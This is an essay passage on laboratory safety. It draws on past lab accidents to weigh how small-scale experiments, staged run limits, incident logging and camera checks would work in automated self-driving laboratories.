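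Laboratories run by people still have accidents, from both known and unexpected hazards. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) describes the death of Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles. In December 2008, a syringe of tert-butyllithium, which ignites in air, came apart in her hands and set her sweater on fire. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns eighteen days later. That hazard was well known. In 2021, a failed laptop battery started a fire that destroyed a chemistry laboratory in Vienna, and few people would have put a laptop on a list of chemical hazards. According to Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer*, there is too little data to understand the hazards in academic laboratories, so nobody can say precisely how well the traditional safety methods work.

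Keeping experiments small is the precaution that carries over best to automated work, because it limits even harm that nobody predicted. A millilitre of a reacting mixture can release only a thousandth as much heat as a litre. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, says that small quantities keep most incidents in these laboratories small. It makes an exception for biology because organisms reproduce. If cells divide once a day, one cell becomes about a billion in 30 days. The effects of many small experiments can also add up. If each run leaves a millilitre of waste, a thousand runs produce a litre of it.

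Staged increases carry over less well, because they depend on time as well as on the number of runs. If a harm takes 30 days to appear, a laboratory that does four runs a day will have done 120 by then, and one that does 40 a day will have done 1,200. An automated laboratory could limit each new kind of experiment to four runs a day for the first month. This would slow it down only where the hazards are unfamiliar, which seems reasonable. But somebody has to decide what counts as a new kind of experiment, which is much easier when the experiment has three adjustable settings than when it follows a protocol that a language model has just written.

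Incident reporting could work better in automated laboratories than in human ones, because the machines can log every command and every laboratory with the same software could adopt a new rule the day it is written. But a command log won't show a spill that no sensor detected, and there may be no chemist in the room who might have smelled it. Cameras can help, and in the two-stage check that Veeramani and colleagues built, only the second network needs a clear list of possible objects. A shared rule also usually comes after at least one laboratory has had the accident or a near miss. That may be too late if the harm is irreversible, so the laboratory has to rely mainly on small scales and physical containment to limit such harm.
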